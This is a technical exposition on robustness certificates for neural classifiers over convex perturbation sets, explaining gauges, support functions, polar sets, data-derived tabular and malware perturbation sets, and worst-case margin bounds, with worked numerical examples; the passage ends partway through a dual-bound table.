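# Certifying neural classifiers over convex perturbation sets described by gauge functions

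## What a robustness certificate states

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change from a set specified beforehand can alter the class a trained classifier assigns to a particular input. Most of the work concerns neural networks that classify images, though the same kind of proof applies to a malware filter or a fraud detector.

Such proofs are needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from inputs it gets right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to two groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues, who were studying security, showed that an attacker could evade support vector machines and neural networks by perturbing inputs at test time. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered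 inputs "adversarial examples". Many defences followed, but they typically withstood the attacks known when they appeared and then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones. A proof avoids this problem because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Scores, the margin and ReLU networks

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes one score for each class. It then assigns the class with the highest score. Write f_j(x) for the score of class j, and y for the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score:

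m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_j(x), with the maximum over all classes j other than y.

If a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the margin is 2. The classification is right when the margin is positive. A margin of zero is a tie, which is safest to count as a failure.

Much of the certification literature deals with ReLU networks, which *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), defines layer by layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). All units in a layer receive the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The last layer has no ReLU, and its sums are the scores. A unit is active where its sum is positive and inactive where its sum is negative. Over any region of inputs in which no unit switches between active and inactive, the network is a linear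 function plus a constant. ReLU networks are hard to certify because of the units that switch somewhere among the perturbed inputs.

### The set of perturbations

A perturbation d is the difference between an altered input x + d and the original input x. Each certificate must cover every perturbation in a set C. Here C is always a closed convex set that contains the zero perturbation. Convex means that if two perturbations belong to C, so does every point on the straight line between them.

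The usual choice is a norm ball, which contains every perturbation whose length is at most a given radius. Three ways of measuring length are common. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the l2 norm is Euclidean length, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. The perturbation (0.3, −0.4) has length 0.7 by the first, 0.5 by the second and 0.4 by the third. In two dimensions the balls are a diamond, a circle and a square. For an image with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, an l-infinity ball of radius 2/255 allows every pixel to change at once by up to two steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

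Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends the norm ball as a threat model that makes the adversary's power explicit and reproducible, without claiming that it captures what people see as similar. The norm ball is still often the wrong set. The columns of a data table have different units and ranges, so equal numerical changes take unequal effort. *CaFA* (2025), a study of attacks on tabular classifiers, therefore measures distance on a standardised scale. Some features of a malware file cannot change without breaking the file, so *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) gives each feature its own radius. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, restrict the allowed region to valid pixel values between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only get brighter.

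A ball with such a piece cut off is still convex but no longer symmetric, so it is not the ball of any norm. For these sets, the gauge replaces the norm. It is the smallest factor by which the convex set C must be scaled to contain a given perturbation. Convex sets do not describe every kind of perturbation well. A change of camera angle, for example, moves pixels nonlinearly, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) treats these changes as a separate problem.

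### Certification as a minimisation

The question is whether m(x + d) is positive for every d in C. That comes down to a single number:

the minimum of m(x + d) over all d in C.

The margin is the smallest of the differences f_y − f_j, so one can minimise each difference separately and keep the smallest result. Li et al. and Zhao both set the problem up this way. Finding the exact minimum for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so most methods compute a provable lower bound b on it instead.

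If b is positive, the input is certified: every perturbed input has a margin of at least b, so the correct class outscores all the others everywhere in x + C. If b is zero or negative, the method has failed to certify the input. According to Li and colleagues, this can mean either that the input is not robust or that the method is too loose. For example, if the true minimum margin is 0.2, a method that returns 0.1 certifies the input, but a looser method that returns −0.3 does not.

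A certificate can refer to the correct class when the true label y is available, as it is when a developer tests on labelled data. A system in use has no access to y and must substitute the predicted class, so it can prove only that the prediction stays the same throughout the set. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby.

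### Failed attacks, soundness and completeness

An attack searches C for a perturbation with a margin of zero or less. It typically starts somewhere in C, moves in the direction that lowers the margin, and steps back into C whenever it leaves. If it finds such a perturbation, no certificate for C can exist. If it doesn't, the lowest margin it found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound.

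A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with 26 small networks trained to misclassify chosen points inside l-infinity balls of radius 0.2 or 0.5 and to resist attack everywhere else. It attacks the networks with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. In 206 cases, all of these attacks failed to find an error even though one had been planted. In the two networks where the distance was measured, the planted points lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, so the regions of error were very thin. The networks were trained to make these errors hard to find, so the count does not estimate how often attacks miss errors in ordinary networks.

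A verification method is sound if it never certifies a set that contains a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every safe set. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a program that runs an attack and answers "safe" whenever the attack fails is complete, because every attack fails on a safe set, but it is not sound. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but certifies nothing. A certificate requires soundness, while completeness is desirable but optional and takes a lot of computation. Tjeng and colleagues observe that under a time limit, complete methods leave some inputs undecided, just as incomplete ones do.

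The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this order of priorities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for "unknown", and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

A verifier whose method is sound can still give wrong certificates if its code has bugs. When Zhou and colleagues ran four established verifiers on their cases with planted counterexamples, three wrongly claimed to have verified some of the networks. They traced the errors in two of the three to a shared software library. The library computed bounds as if the window of an average-pooling layer (a layer that averages neighbouring values) always moved by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window did not. The library's developers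 have since fixed this. Even without such bugs, the certificates discussed here strictly apply to the network as a mathematical function, while the running program rounds its numbers and may add them up in a different order on different hardware. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the function need not hold for the program, and they construct networks designed to exploit the difference. For an honestly trained network, the difference matters mostly when the margin is very close to zero.

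### Certified accuracy

A certificate applies to one input. To evaluate a whole classifier, researchers report its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which the method certifies the stated set. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the share of test inputs on which the classifier is both correct and robust, and accuracy under a strong attack is an upper bound.

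*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. For l-infinity perturbations of radius 2/255, averaged over six training runs, the networks classified 81.59% of the unperturbed test images correctly. They still classified 70.62% correctly under AutoAttack, and the verifier certified 64.43%. The truly robust share therefore lies in the fairly narrow range between 64.43% and 70.62%.

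The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be very wide. De Palma also tested a network trained purely on attacked images, a procedure called adversarial training. It withstood AutoAttack on 73.26% of the test images, better than the networks above. Yet the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images, with up to 600 seconds for each. We cannot tell from these two figures whether most of the remaining images are safe or the attack missed something. The network may well be more robust than the others, but these tools cannot prove it within the time limit.

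For a small enough network, verification can determine exactly what fraction of test images have adversarial examples. Tjeng and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier against l-infinity perturbations of radius 0.1. They found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none within that radius.

### The critical scale

A yes or no for a single set C gives no hint of how much room is left. A more informative question is how far C could grow before something goes wrong. Write tC for the set that results from multiplying every perturbation in C by the factor t. The critical scale is

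t* = the supremum of the factors t ≥ 0 for which m(x + d) > 0 for every d in tC.

If the classifier already gets x itself wrong, no factor qualifies, and t* is 0 by convention.

When C is the ball of radius 1 for some norm, tC is the ball of radius t. For a correctly classified input, and with ties counted as changes, the critical scale then equals the robust radius, which Zhao defines as the infimum of the lengths of all perturbations that change the answer. Zhao's definition covers only norms, and extending it to a general C requires that tC contain sC whenever 0 ≤ s < t. Any point of sC can be written as s·d with d in C, which equals t times (s/t)·d. The point (s/t)·d lies on the line segment between the zero change and d. Both endpoints belong to C and C is convex, so (s/t)·d is in C and s·d is in tC.

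If one scale is safe, every smaller scale is therefore safe too, so a verifier can be used to search for the critical scale t* by bisection. Each step tests a factor, then moves up if the verifier certifies it and down if not. This converges to t* if the verifier is complete, but if it is only sound, the largest factor it certifies is a lower bound on t* and may be much too small. If C is bounded and the margin is continuous, as it is for every ReLU network, C itself is safe exactly when t* is greater than 1.

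### A running example

The arithmetic in later sections uses one network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two ReLU units. The correct class has the constant score 3, and the only other class has the score ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). The margin is

m(x) = 3 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

At the unperturbed input x = (1, 0), both units output 1, so m = 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and the classification is correct.

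The perturbation set C is the box of all d = (d1, d2) with |d1| at most 0.1 and |d2| at most 1.5. The second feature can change by up to fifteen times as much as the first, as could easily happen if the two had different units. None of the three usual norm balls has this shape.

The perturbation (0, 1.5) moves the input to (1, 1.5). The first unit outputs 2.5. The sum inside the second unit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so that unit switches off and outputs 0, and the margin is 0.5. At the corner (0.1, 1.5), the input is (1.1, 1.5), the units output 2.6 and 0, and the margin falls to 0.4. The minimum over the box is therefore at most 0.4, but these two evaluations are not enough to determine whether it is positive.

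## Describing a convex set of perturbations by its gauge

In the running example's box, the perturbations (0.1, 0) and (0, 1.5) each change one feature by the maximum allowed amount. The gauge assigns 1 to both, even though the second is fifteen times as long, because it measures a perturbation's length relative to how far the set extends in that direction.

For a closed convex set C that contains zero, the gauge of a perturbation d is

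γ(d) = the infimum of the factors t > 0 for which d belongs to tC.

If no factor is large enough, the gauge is infinite. Many textbooks call the gauge the Minkowski functional. For the box in the example, the gauge is the larger of |d1|/0.1 and |d2|/1.5. For the perturbation (0.05, 0.3), these ratios are 0.5 and 0.2, so its gauge is 0.5.

A perturbation belongs to C exactly when its gauge is at most 1. If d is in C, then d lies in tC for t = 1, so γ(d) ≤ 1. Conversely, suppose γ(d) ≤ 1. The sets tC grow with t, so d lies in tC, and d/t lies in C, for every t above 1. As t falls towards 1, d/t approaches d, so d is in C because C is closed. According to Friedlander, Macêdo and Pong (2013), in *Gauge optimization and duality*, C is the only closed convex set containing zero that has this gauge.

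Zhao's definition of the robust radius extends to any C if we replace the norm with the gauge. The critical scale t* is then the infimum of γ(d) over all perturbations d that change the answer, meaning m(x + d) ≤ 0. If such a perturbation has gauge s, it lies in tC for every t > s, so t* ≤ s. Conversely, if t is below the infimum, tC contains no such perturbation and is safe.

### When a gauge is a norm

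Every gauge is positively homogeneous, which means that γ(sd) = sγ(d) for every s > 0. This holds because sd lies in tC exactly when d lies in (t/s)C.

Every gauge is also subadditive: γ(d + e) ≤ γ(d) + γ(e). To see this, write d = a·c and e = b·c′, where c and c′ are points of C and a and b are positive. Then

d + e = (a + b) · [ (a/(a + b))·c + (b/(a + b))·c′ ].

The point in brackets lies on the line segment between c and c′, so it belongs to C by convexity, and the gauge of d + e is at most a + b. Since a and b can be as close to γ(d) and γ(e) as we like, the inequality follows. (If either gauge is infinite, there is nothing to prove.)

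Friedlander and colleagues describe norms as the gauges that are finite everywhere, symmetric, and zero only at the origin. The gauge of a convex set C is finite everywhere if C contains a small ball around the origin, symmetric if C contains −d whenever it contains d, and zero only at the origin if C is bounded. Realistic perturbation sets can lack any of these three properties.

The mildest way a gauge can fail to be a norm is by being asymmetric, since a norm gives a perturbation d and its opposite −d the same length. For example, if a sensor reading can rise by at most 0.3 and fall by at most 0.1, a rise of 0.3 has gauge 1 and a fall of 0.3 has gauge 3.

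If zero lies on the boundary of C, the gauge is infinite in some directions. For example, a perturbation that darkens an already black pixel has an infinite gauge because no positive multiple of C contains it.

If the attacker cannot change some features, C lies in a lower-dimensional subspace, and the gauge is infinite for any perturbation that changes one or more of them. *Dualistic operational characterization of device-dependent correlation sets via convex analysis* (Nogami and Lee, 2026) studies correlations between quantum measurements and obtains a similar gauge, which has a finite formula on one subspace and is infinite everywhere else.

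An unbounded C has the opposite effect. If |d1| is at most 0.1 and d2 is free, the gauge is |d1|/0.1, so the perturbation (0, 1000) has gauge zero. Fan, Jeong and colleagues (2019) prove in *Polar Alignment and Atomic Decomposition* that the gauge is zero exactly along the directions in which the set is unbounded. If an error lies in one of these directions, the critical scale is zero. In practice, almost every feature has a smallest and a largest valid value, and adding those limits makes the set bounded.

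### The support function and the polar set

The gauge measures a single perturbation. Certification also requires the worst perturbation in the whole set, and for linear functions the support function provides it. Let g be a list of coefficients, one per feature, and let g·d = g1d1 + g2d2 + … be the resulting linear function of d. The support function of C is

σ(g) = the supremum of g·d over all d in C.

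For the box in the running example and g = (2, −1), the maximiser takes the upper limit of the first coordinate, where the coefficient is positive, and the lower limit of the second, where it is negative. The maximiser is therefore (0.1, −1.5), and σ(g) = 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7.

The smallest value of g·d over C is −σ(−g). If C is symmetric, this equals −σ(g), and papers about norm balls rarely distinguish the two. They can differ when C is asymmetric. For the sensor reading above, whose change d lies between −0.1 and 0.3, the function −d can fall to −0.3. The maximum of −d is 0.1, so the norm-ball formula −σ(g) would give a lower bound of −0.1, and a certificate based on that bound would be unsound.

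The gauge and the support function together satisfy an inequality that later sections use repeatedly:

g·d ≤ σ(g) · γ(d), whenever both factors are finite.

If γ(d) is positive, then d/γ(d) has gauge 1 and so belongs to C. Hence g·d/γ(d) is at most σ(g), and multiplying by γ(d) gives the result. If γ(d) is zero, every positive multiple of d belongs to C. A positive g·d would then make σ(g) infinite, so g·d is at most zero. In the running example, with g = (2, −1) and d = (0.05, −0.3), the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 1.7 × 0.5 = 0.85.

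When C is the unit ball of the l2 norm, both functions equal the l2 norm and the result is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the unit ball of another lp norm, the result is Hölder's inequality, which pairs the l1 norm with the l-infinity norm, for example. Fan and colleagues derive both inequalities as special cases and call d and g aligned when the two sides are equal. A maximiser of g·d over C is always aligned with g, so no smaller constant could replace σ(g).

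The polar set of C contains every g for which g·d is at most 1 for all d in C, or equivalently every g with σ(g) ≤ 1. For the running example's box, the condition is 0.1|g1| + 1.5|g2| ≤ 1. This is a diamond with corners at (±10, 0) and (0, ±2/3), long in the direction in which the box is narrow. The support function of C is the gauge of its polar. Since the polar of the polar is C itself, the gauge of C is also the support function of the polar, so

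γ(d) = the supremum of g·d over all g with σ(g) ≤ 1.

Any g with positive, finite σ(g) gives the lower bound g·d/σ(g) on the gauge, so a single linear function is enough to prove that a perturbation lies outside a given multiple of C.

### Formulas for common sets

In the table below, ‖d‖₁, ‖d‖₂ and ‖d‖∞ are the usual norms, r is a positive radius, and Σ is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The coefficients g are not all zero. A linear programme is a problem of optimising a linear function under linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems reliably, even with thousands of variables.

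| Set C | Gauge γ(d) | Support function σ(g) | A maximising point |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 ball of radius r | ‖d‖₁ / r | r‖g‖∞ | r·sign(g_i) in one coordinate i where g is largest in size, 0 elsewhere |
| l2 ball of radius r | ‖d‖₂ / r | r‖g‖₂ | r·g / ‖g‖₂ |
| l-infinity ball of radius r | ‖d‖∞ / r | r‖g‖₁ | r·sign(g_i) in every coordinate i |
| Asymmetric box, −a_i ≤ d_i ≤ b_i with a_i, b_i ≥ 0 | largest of all d_i/b_i and −d_i/a_i | sum over i of max(b_i·g_i, −a_i·g_i) | b_i where g_i is positive, −a_i where it is negative |
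| Ellipsoid, dᵀΣ⁻¹d ≤ r² | √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) / r | r√(gᵀΣg) | r·Σg / √(gᵀΣg) |
| Polytope from inequalities, a_k·d ≤ b_k with b_k > 0 | largest of 0 and all a_k·d / b_k | linear programme: maximise g·d subject to the inequalities | a solution of that programme |
| Polytope from vertices v_1, …, v_K, with zero inside or on the boundary | linear programme: minimise the sum of weights w_k ≥ 0 for which d = Σ_k w_k·v_k | largest of all g·v_k | the vertex v_k that attains it |

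If a_i = 0 or b_i = 0, the box does not extend in the corresponding direction along coordinate i. The ratio for that direction is infinite if d_i points that way, and is taken to be 0 if d_i = 0.

The formula for the vertices comes from Fan and colleagues, who show that the gauge of a convex hull is the smallest total weight needed to assemble d from the points. A polytope is a convex set with flat sides and finitely many corners. The last two rows show that which function is easy to compute depends on how the polytope is described. With inequalities, the gauge takes one pass through the list, while the support function needs an optimisation; with vertices, the reverse is true.

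Converting from one description to the other is usually impractical in high dimensions. A box in n dimensions has 2n sides but 2ⁿ corners, and an l1 ball has 2n corners but 2ⁿ sides. For a 32 by 32 colour image, n = 3,072. Boxes and l1 balls are manageable only because both of their functions have simple formulas that don't require listing every side or corner. Friedlander and colleagues warn that a closed convex set need not have a gauge with an explicit formula.

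### Combining sets

Practical perturbation sets often combine simpler ones. A split of a vector is a way of writing it as a sum u + v. The following rules hold for bounded sets C and D.

| Combination | Gauge at d | Support function at g |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection of C and D | max of γ_C(d) and γ_D(d) | infimum over splits g = u + v of σ_C(u) + σ_D(v) |
| Convex hull of the union | infimum over splits d = u + v of γ_C(u) + γ_D(v) | max of σ_C(g) and σ_D(g) |
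| Minkowski sum, all c + c′ with c in C and c′ in D | infimum over splits d = u + v of max of γ_C(u) and γ_D(v) | σ_C(g) + σ_D(g) |
| Linear image, all Mz with z in C | infimum of γ_C(z) over z with Mz = d | σ_C(Mᵀg) |
| Preimage, all d with Md in C | γ_C(Md) | infimum of σ_C(u) over u with Mᵀu = g |

The simple entries follow from the definitions. A perturbation lies in a multiple of the intersection when it lies in the same multiple of both sets, so the intersection's gauge is the larger of the two gauges. A linear function attains its maximum over a hull at a point of one of the original sets. Over a Minkowski sum, the attacker chooses the two parts independently, so the maxima add. For a linear image, g·(Mz) = (Mᵀg)·z. This last rule gives the ellipsoid's support function, because the ellipsoid is the image of the l2 ball of radius r under the square root of Σ.

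Hulls, sums and images are easy to compute with the support function, and intersections and preimages are easy to compute with the gauge. Certification relies mainly on the support function, because a verifier has to find the worst case of many linear functions over the same set. The gauge is useful for measuring adversarial examples found by an attack, or for checking whether a perturbation is allowed.

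The Minkowski sum suits an attacker who can combine two kinds of change. Suppose the attacker can shift the brightness of a whole image by up to 0.1 and also change each pixel by up to 0.01. The support function is then 0.01 times the sum of the |g_i| plus 0.1 times the absolute value of the sum of the g_i. For two pixels with g = (1, −1), the brightness shift cancels out and the support function equals 0.02. The smallest l-infinity ball that contains the set has radius 0.11 and gives 0.22, so a certificate based on that ball would have to allow for a change eleven times larger.

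When the features fall into two separate groups, the perturbation set depends on whether the attacker has a full budget for each group or one budget shared between them. With separate budgets, the gauge of the combined set is the larger of the two groups' gauges, and the support function is the sum of their support functions. With a shared budget, the gauge is the sum of the groups' gauges, and Friedlander and colleagues show that the support function is the larger of their support functions.

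A verifier that maximises g·d over one convex set and then clips the result to another can underestimate the maximum over their intersection, which makes it unsound. Suppose d lies in the l2 ball of radius 1 in two dimensions, with |d1| restricted to at most 0.5, and g = (1, 1). The maximiser over the ball is (0.71, 0.71), and clipping its first coordinate to 0.5 gives the value 1.21. The true maximum is 1.37, at (0.5, 0.87), because reducing the first coordinate leaves room in the ball to increase the second. Ignoring the restriction gives 1.41, which is sound but slightly loose. In general, any split g = u + v gives an upper bound over the intersection of C and D, since g·d = u·d + v·d ≤ σ_C(u) + σ_D(v) for every d in both sets. A verifier can therefore stop searching for the best split at any time and still have a sound certificate.

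### Ranges, one-way changes and valid inputs

For tabular data, the simplest reasonable set is a box whose width is set separately for each feature, for instance as a fixed multiple of the column's standard deviation. This applies the idea behind CaFA's standardised scale for distances to boxes. Using each column's full range is more fragile, because a single extreme value in the training data can make the box many times wider.

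An asymmetric box with one side at zero covers changes that go in only one direction. The standard example is malware, where most attacks that modify real files only add content, because removing something could break the program. A count of objects in the file can therefore rise but not fall. The one-way limit has to hold for the features that the classifier receives, and it may not hold for every feature computed from the file. For example, if a feature records the share of bytes with a certain value, adding other bytes lowers it.

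When perturbations are clipped to keep inputs valid, scaling the clipped set can give a different result from scaling the allowance and then clipping. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and an allowance of 0.2 in each direction. The clipped set C is the interval from −0.2 to 0.1. Doubling C gives −0.4 to 0.2, which includes an invalid brightness of 1.1. Doubling the allowance before clipping gives −0.4 to 0.1. The two families of sets agree at t = 1, so a certificate for C itself is not affected, but their critical scales can differ.

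For t above 1, tC contains the set with the allowance scaled by t, so a certificate for tC covers that set. For t below 1 the inclusion reverses, so certifying half of C does not prove robustness to half the allowance. Half of C runs from −0.1 to 0.05, while half the allowance permits everything from −0.1 to 0.1. The sets with a fixed valid range grow with t, so bisection works for them too. But they are not multiples of a single set, so the smallest allowance that reaches an error is not the smallest value of C's gauge at an error. Papers that report a minimum distance within valid inputs, as Tjeng and colleagues do, use the fixed range.

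### Sets derived from data

A box treats features as if they varied independently. If two features usually rise and fall together, an ellipsoid built from their covariance matrix Σ takes this into account. The matrix records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The Mahalanobis distance is √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), which is the gauge of the ellipsoid in the table up to the factor r. Suppose two features have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9. The perturbations (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean length, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47, because the second moves the features in opposite directions when they usually move together.

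Covariance matrices of real tables are often singular, for example when one column is the sum of two others. The inverse then does not exist, and the ellipsoid is flat, with an infinite gauge for perturbations that violate the sum. The support function r√(gᵀΣg) does not need the inverse, so one can still certify over the set. This is appropriate if the system computes the total itself, since an attacker then cannot violate the sum, but not if all three columns are typed into a form, where an attacker can enter a total that doesn't match.

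*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, by Ecenaz Erdemir and colleagues (2021), is an early attempt to build such sets for certification. They require ‖Ωd‖ ≤ ε for a matrix Ω, so the set is a preimage of a norm ball. One choice of Ω gives the Mahalanobis distance, with the covariance of either all the training data or only the class that the attacker wants to imitate. Two other choices are diagonal and permit larger changes in features that matter more, as measured by either their correlation with the label or their Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. For malware, Ω can also be a mask that permits changes only in the features that known attacks can alter.

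The mask shows why it matters whether a set is the image or the preimage of a ball. If Ω has a 1 for each changeable feature and a 0 for each fixed one, the preimage, defined by ‖Ωd‖ ≤ ε, is unbounded along the features that should stay fixed. In training, Erdemir and colleagues instead use the image of the ball under the mask, which is flat because only the permitted features change.

Their experiments cover Windows programs (the EMBER dataset, with 2,381 features), PDF files, 1,000 German credit applications and 41,354 samples from Twitter accounts. They trained networks on inputs perturbed within uniform balls or within their own sets, keeping the average l2 length of the perturbations the same, and then attacked the networks. On PDF malware, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects in real files failed 11.1% of the time against the ordinarily trained network, 87.4% against the uniformly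 trained one, and 92.9% against the one trained with the imitated class's covariance. The last two had similar accuracy on unmodified files, at 97.64% and 97.83%. On the Twitter data, the covariance-trained networks also did better against standard attacks that do not use the covariance. These results come from attacks, not certificates, but they suggest that training on a data-derived set can help even when the attacker does not follow its shape.

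Erdemir and colleagues adapted a verifier based on linear programming, which replaces a network's exact constraints with looser convex ones. The input set enters the verifier's bound directly through one term, ε‖Ω⁻¹ν‖, where ν is a vector that the verifier computes and the norm is dual to the one used to define the set. By the table of combinations, this term is the set's support function. In general, the term should contain the transpose of Ω⁻¹, but this makes no difference when Ω is diagonal. The set also affects the bounds on the units inside the network.

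They applied the method to 1,000 spammers at ε = 0.3. For the uniformly trained network, the certified share was 34.7% over the uniform ball, 76.8% over the set based on correlation with the label, and 80.2% over the covariance set. They take this as evidence that non-uniform certification is tighter, but the comparison does not show that, because each percentage refers to a different set. The definition of the correlation set also normalises the weights so that none exceeds 1. ‖Ωd‖ is therefore never larger than ‖d‖, and the set contains the whole uniform ball for the same ε. A larger set should be harder to certify, yet its certified share was higher. Either the experiment scaled the sets differently from the definition, or something else changed between the runs.

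Comparing two networks over the same set is fairer. Over the uniform ball, the verifier certified 34.7% of the spammers for the uniformly trained network and 43.0% for the covariance-trained one. Over the covariance set, the shares were nearly equal, at 80.2% and 81.3%. A second method, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent answer, gave a much larger gap. With noise shaped by the covariance of legitimate accounts, it certified 66.5% of samples for the uniformly trained network and 90.1% for the covariance-trained one. There is evidence that data-derived training improves provable robustness, but its strength depends heavily on the verifier, and it comes from one dataset.

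A covariance matrix describes how ordinary inputs differ from each other and contains no information about what an attacker can do. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) proposes the Mahalanobis distance only for judging whether an altered record still resembles the data. That is a good reason to use the ellipsoid if the defender inspects records for oddities. Otherwise, an attacker has no reason to stay inside the ellipsoid, and a certificate for it may not cover the easiest attacks.

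Later work has mostly shaped the noise in randomised methods rather than the set itself. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) compares noise patterns that are fixed in advance, fitted to a whole dataset, or fitted to each input. The patterns fitted to a dataset generally reduced the noise over the most important part of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, the method seems to have found no such fixed region. A single shape for all inputs makes more sense for tables, where each column has a stable meaning, than for photographs, where the meaning of a pixel changes from one image to the next.

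Tables also contain categorical fields, such as profession or country, which have no natural convex perturbation set. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) limits the numeric features by an l2 ball and the categorical ones by the number of fields that the attacker can change. It certified over 30% of the test inputs at numeric radii up to 1.9 when no categorical fields could change, but none beyond a radius of 0.75 when two could. A limit on the number of changes does not define a convex set, because if two perturbations each alter a different field, their midpoint alters both. The same is true of a limit on the number of changed pixels, and a gauge can describe only the convex hull of such sets.

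## The worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the support function gives the critical scale exactly. Suppose there are two classes and the margin is m(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. A perturbation d changes the margin by w·d, whatever the input. The minimum of w·d over C is −σ(−w), so

minimum margin over C = m(x) − σ(−w).

Call σ(−w) the worst drop. Scaling C by t multiplies the worst drop by t as well. If C is bounded and m(x) is positive, tC is therefore safe exactly when t·σ(−w) is less than m(x), and the critical scale is

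t* = m(x) / σ(−w).

If σ(−w) is zero, no perturbation in any multiple of C lowers the margin, and t* is infinite. Otherwise, the same calculation produces an attack. Multiplying the d in C that maximises −w·d by t* gives a perturbation that brings the margin to exactly zero, so the certificate is complete as well as sound.

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, work out the case of an lp ball of radius ε. The worst drop is ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the worst perturbation changes feature i by

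−ε · sign(w_i) · |w_i|^(q−1) / ‖w‖_q^(q−1).

They use these formulas to attack neural networks by replacing the margin with its tangent plane at x. This replacement is exact for a linear classifier but only approximate for a network, so the result does not certify the network's robustness.

### An asymmetric box

Let w = (2, −1) and let the margin at x be 1. The first feature can change by any d1 from −0.2 to 0.4, and the second by any d2 from −0.5 to 0.1. The margin falls when d1 goes down or d2 goes up, so the worst perturbation is (−0.2, 0.1). It reduces the margin by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. The critical scale is the original margin divided by this reduction, 1/0.5 = 2. At twice the worst perturbation, (−0.4, 0.2), the margin falls by 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and reaches zero.

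A tool that accepts only symmetric boxes would have to use the larger box with |d1| at most 0.4 and |d2| at most 0.5. The worst drop over that box is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, which exceeds the margin, so the tool cannot certify the input. The attacker cannot make the perturbation that causes this drop, (−0.4, 0.5).

As with the sensor reading earlier, the sign inside σ(−w) matters: for the original asymmetric box, σ(w) is 1.3 rather than 0.5.

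### Several classes

With more than two classes, each class j has its own weights w_j and constant b_j. The correct class y leads rival j by

m_j + v_j·d, where v_j = w_y − w_j and m_j is the lead at x.

Treating the rivals one at a time, as before, gives

t* = the minimum of m_j / σ(−v_j) over all rivals j.

A rival other than the runner-up can determine the result. In the asymmetric box above, suppose rival A trails by 1 with v_A = (2, −1), and rival B trails by 1.2 with v_B = (−1, 1). Rival A overtakes at scale 2. The worst drop against B is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, so B overtakes first, at scale 1.33, although it starts further behind.

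Subtracting the weights before maximising can give a tighter bound. Suppose the correct class has weights (3, 0) and rival A has weights (1, 1), which gives the same v_A. Taken separately, the correct class's score can fall by 0.6 and A's can rise by 0.5. Adding these gives a drop of 1.1, which is too large to certify, whereas the true worst-case drop is 0.5. The sum is sound but loose because it lets the attacker use one perturbation to lower the first score and a different one to raise the second.

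### Sets without a closed formula

When C is a polytope given by inequalities a_k·d ≤ b_k, the worst drop is the maximum of g·d subject to those inequalities, where g = −w. Finding it is a linear programme. *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial, 2012) replaces such problems with their duals in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must satisfy their constraints for every possible value of uncertain data. The dual here is to minimise Σ_k z_k·b_k over numbers z_k ≥ 0, one per inequality, that satisfy Σ_k z_k·a_k = g.

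The dual is useful because any z that meets its constraints, optimal or not, gives a valid bound. For every d in C,

g·d = Σ_k z_k(a_k·d) ≤ Σ_k z_k·b_k.

For example, suppose the asymmetric box also requires d2 − d1 ≤ 0.2. This rules out the old worst perturbation, for which d2 − d1 = 0.3. With g = (−2, 1), each row below satisfies the dual's constraints.

| Weight on −d1 ≤ 0.2 | Weight on d2 ≤ 0.1 | Weight on d2 − d1 ≤ 0.2 | Bound on the drop | Certified scale |
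|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.50 |

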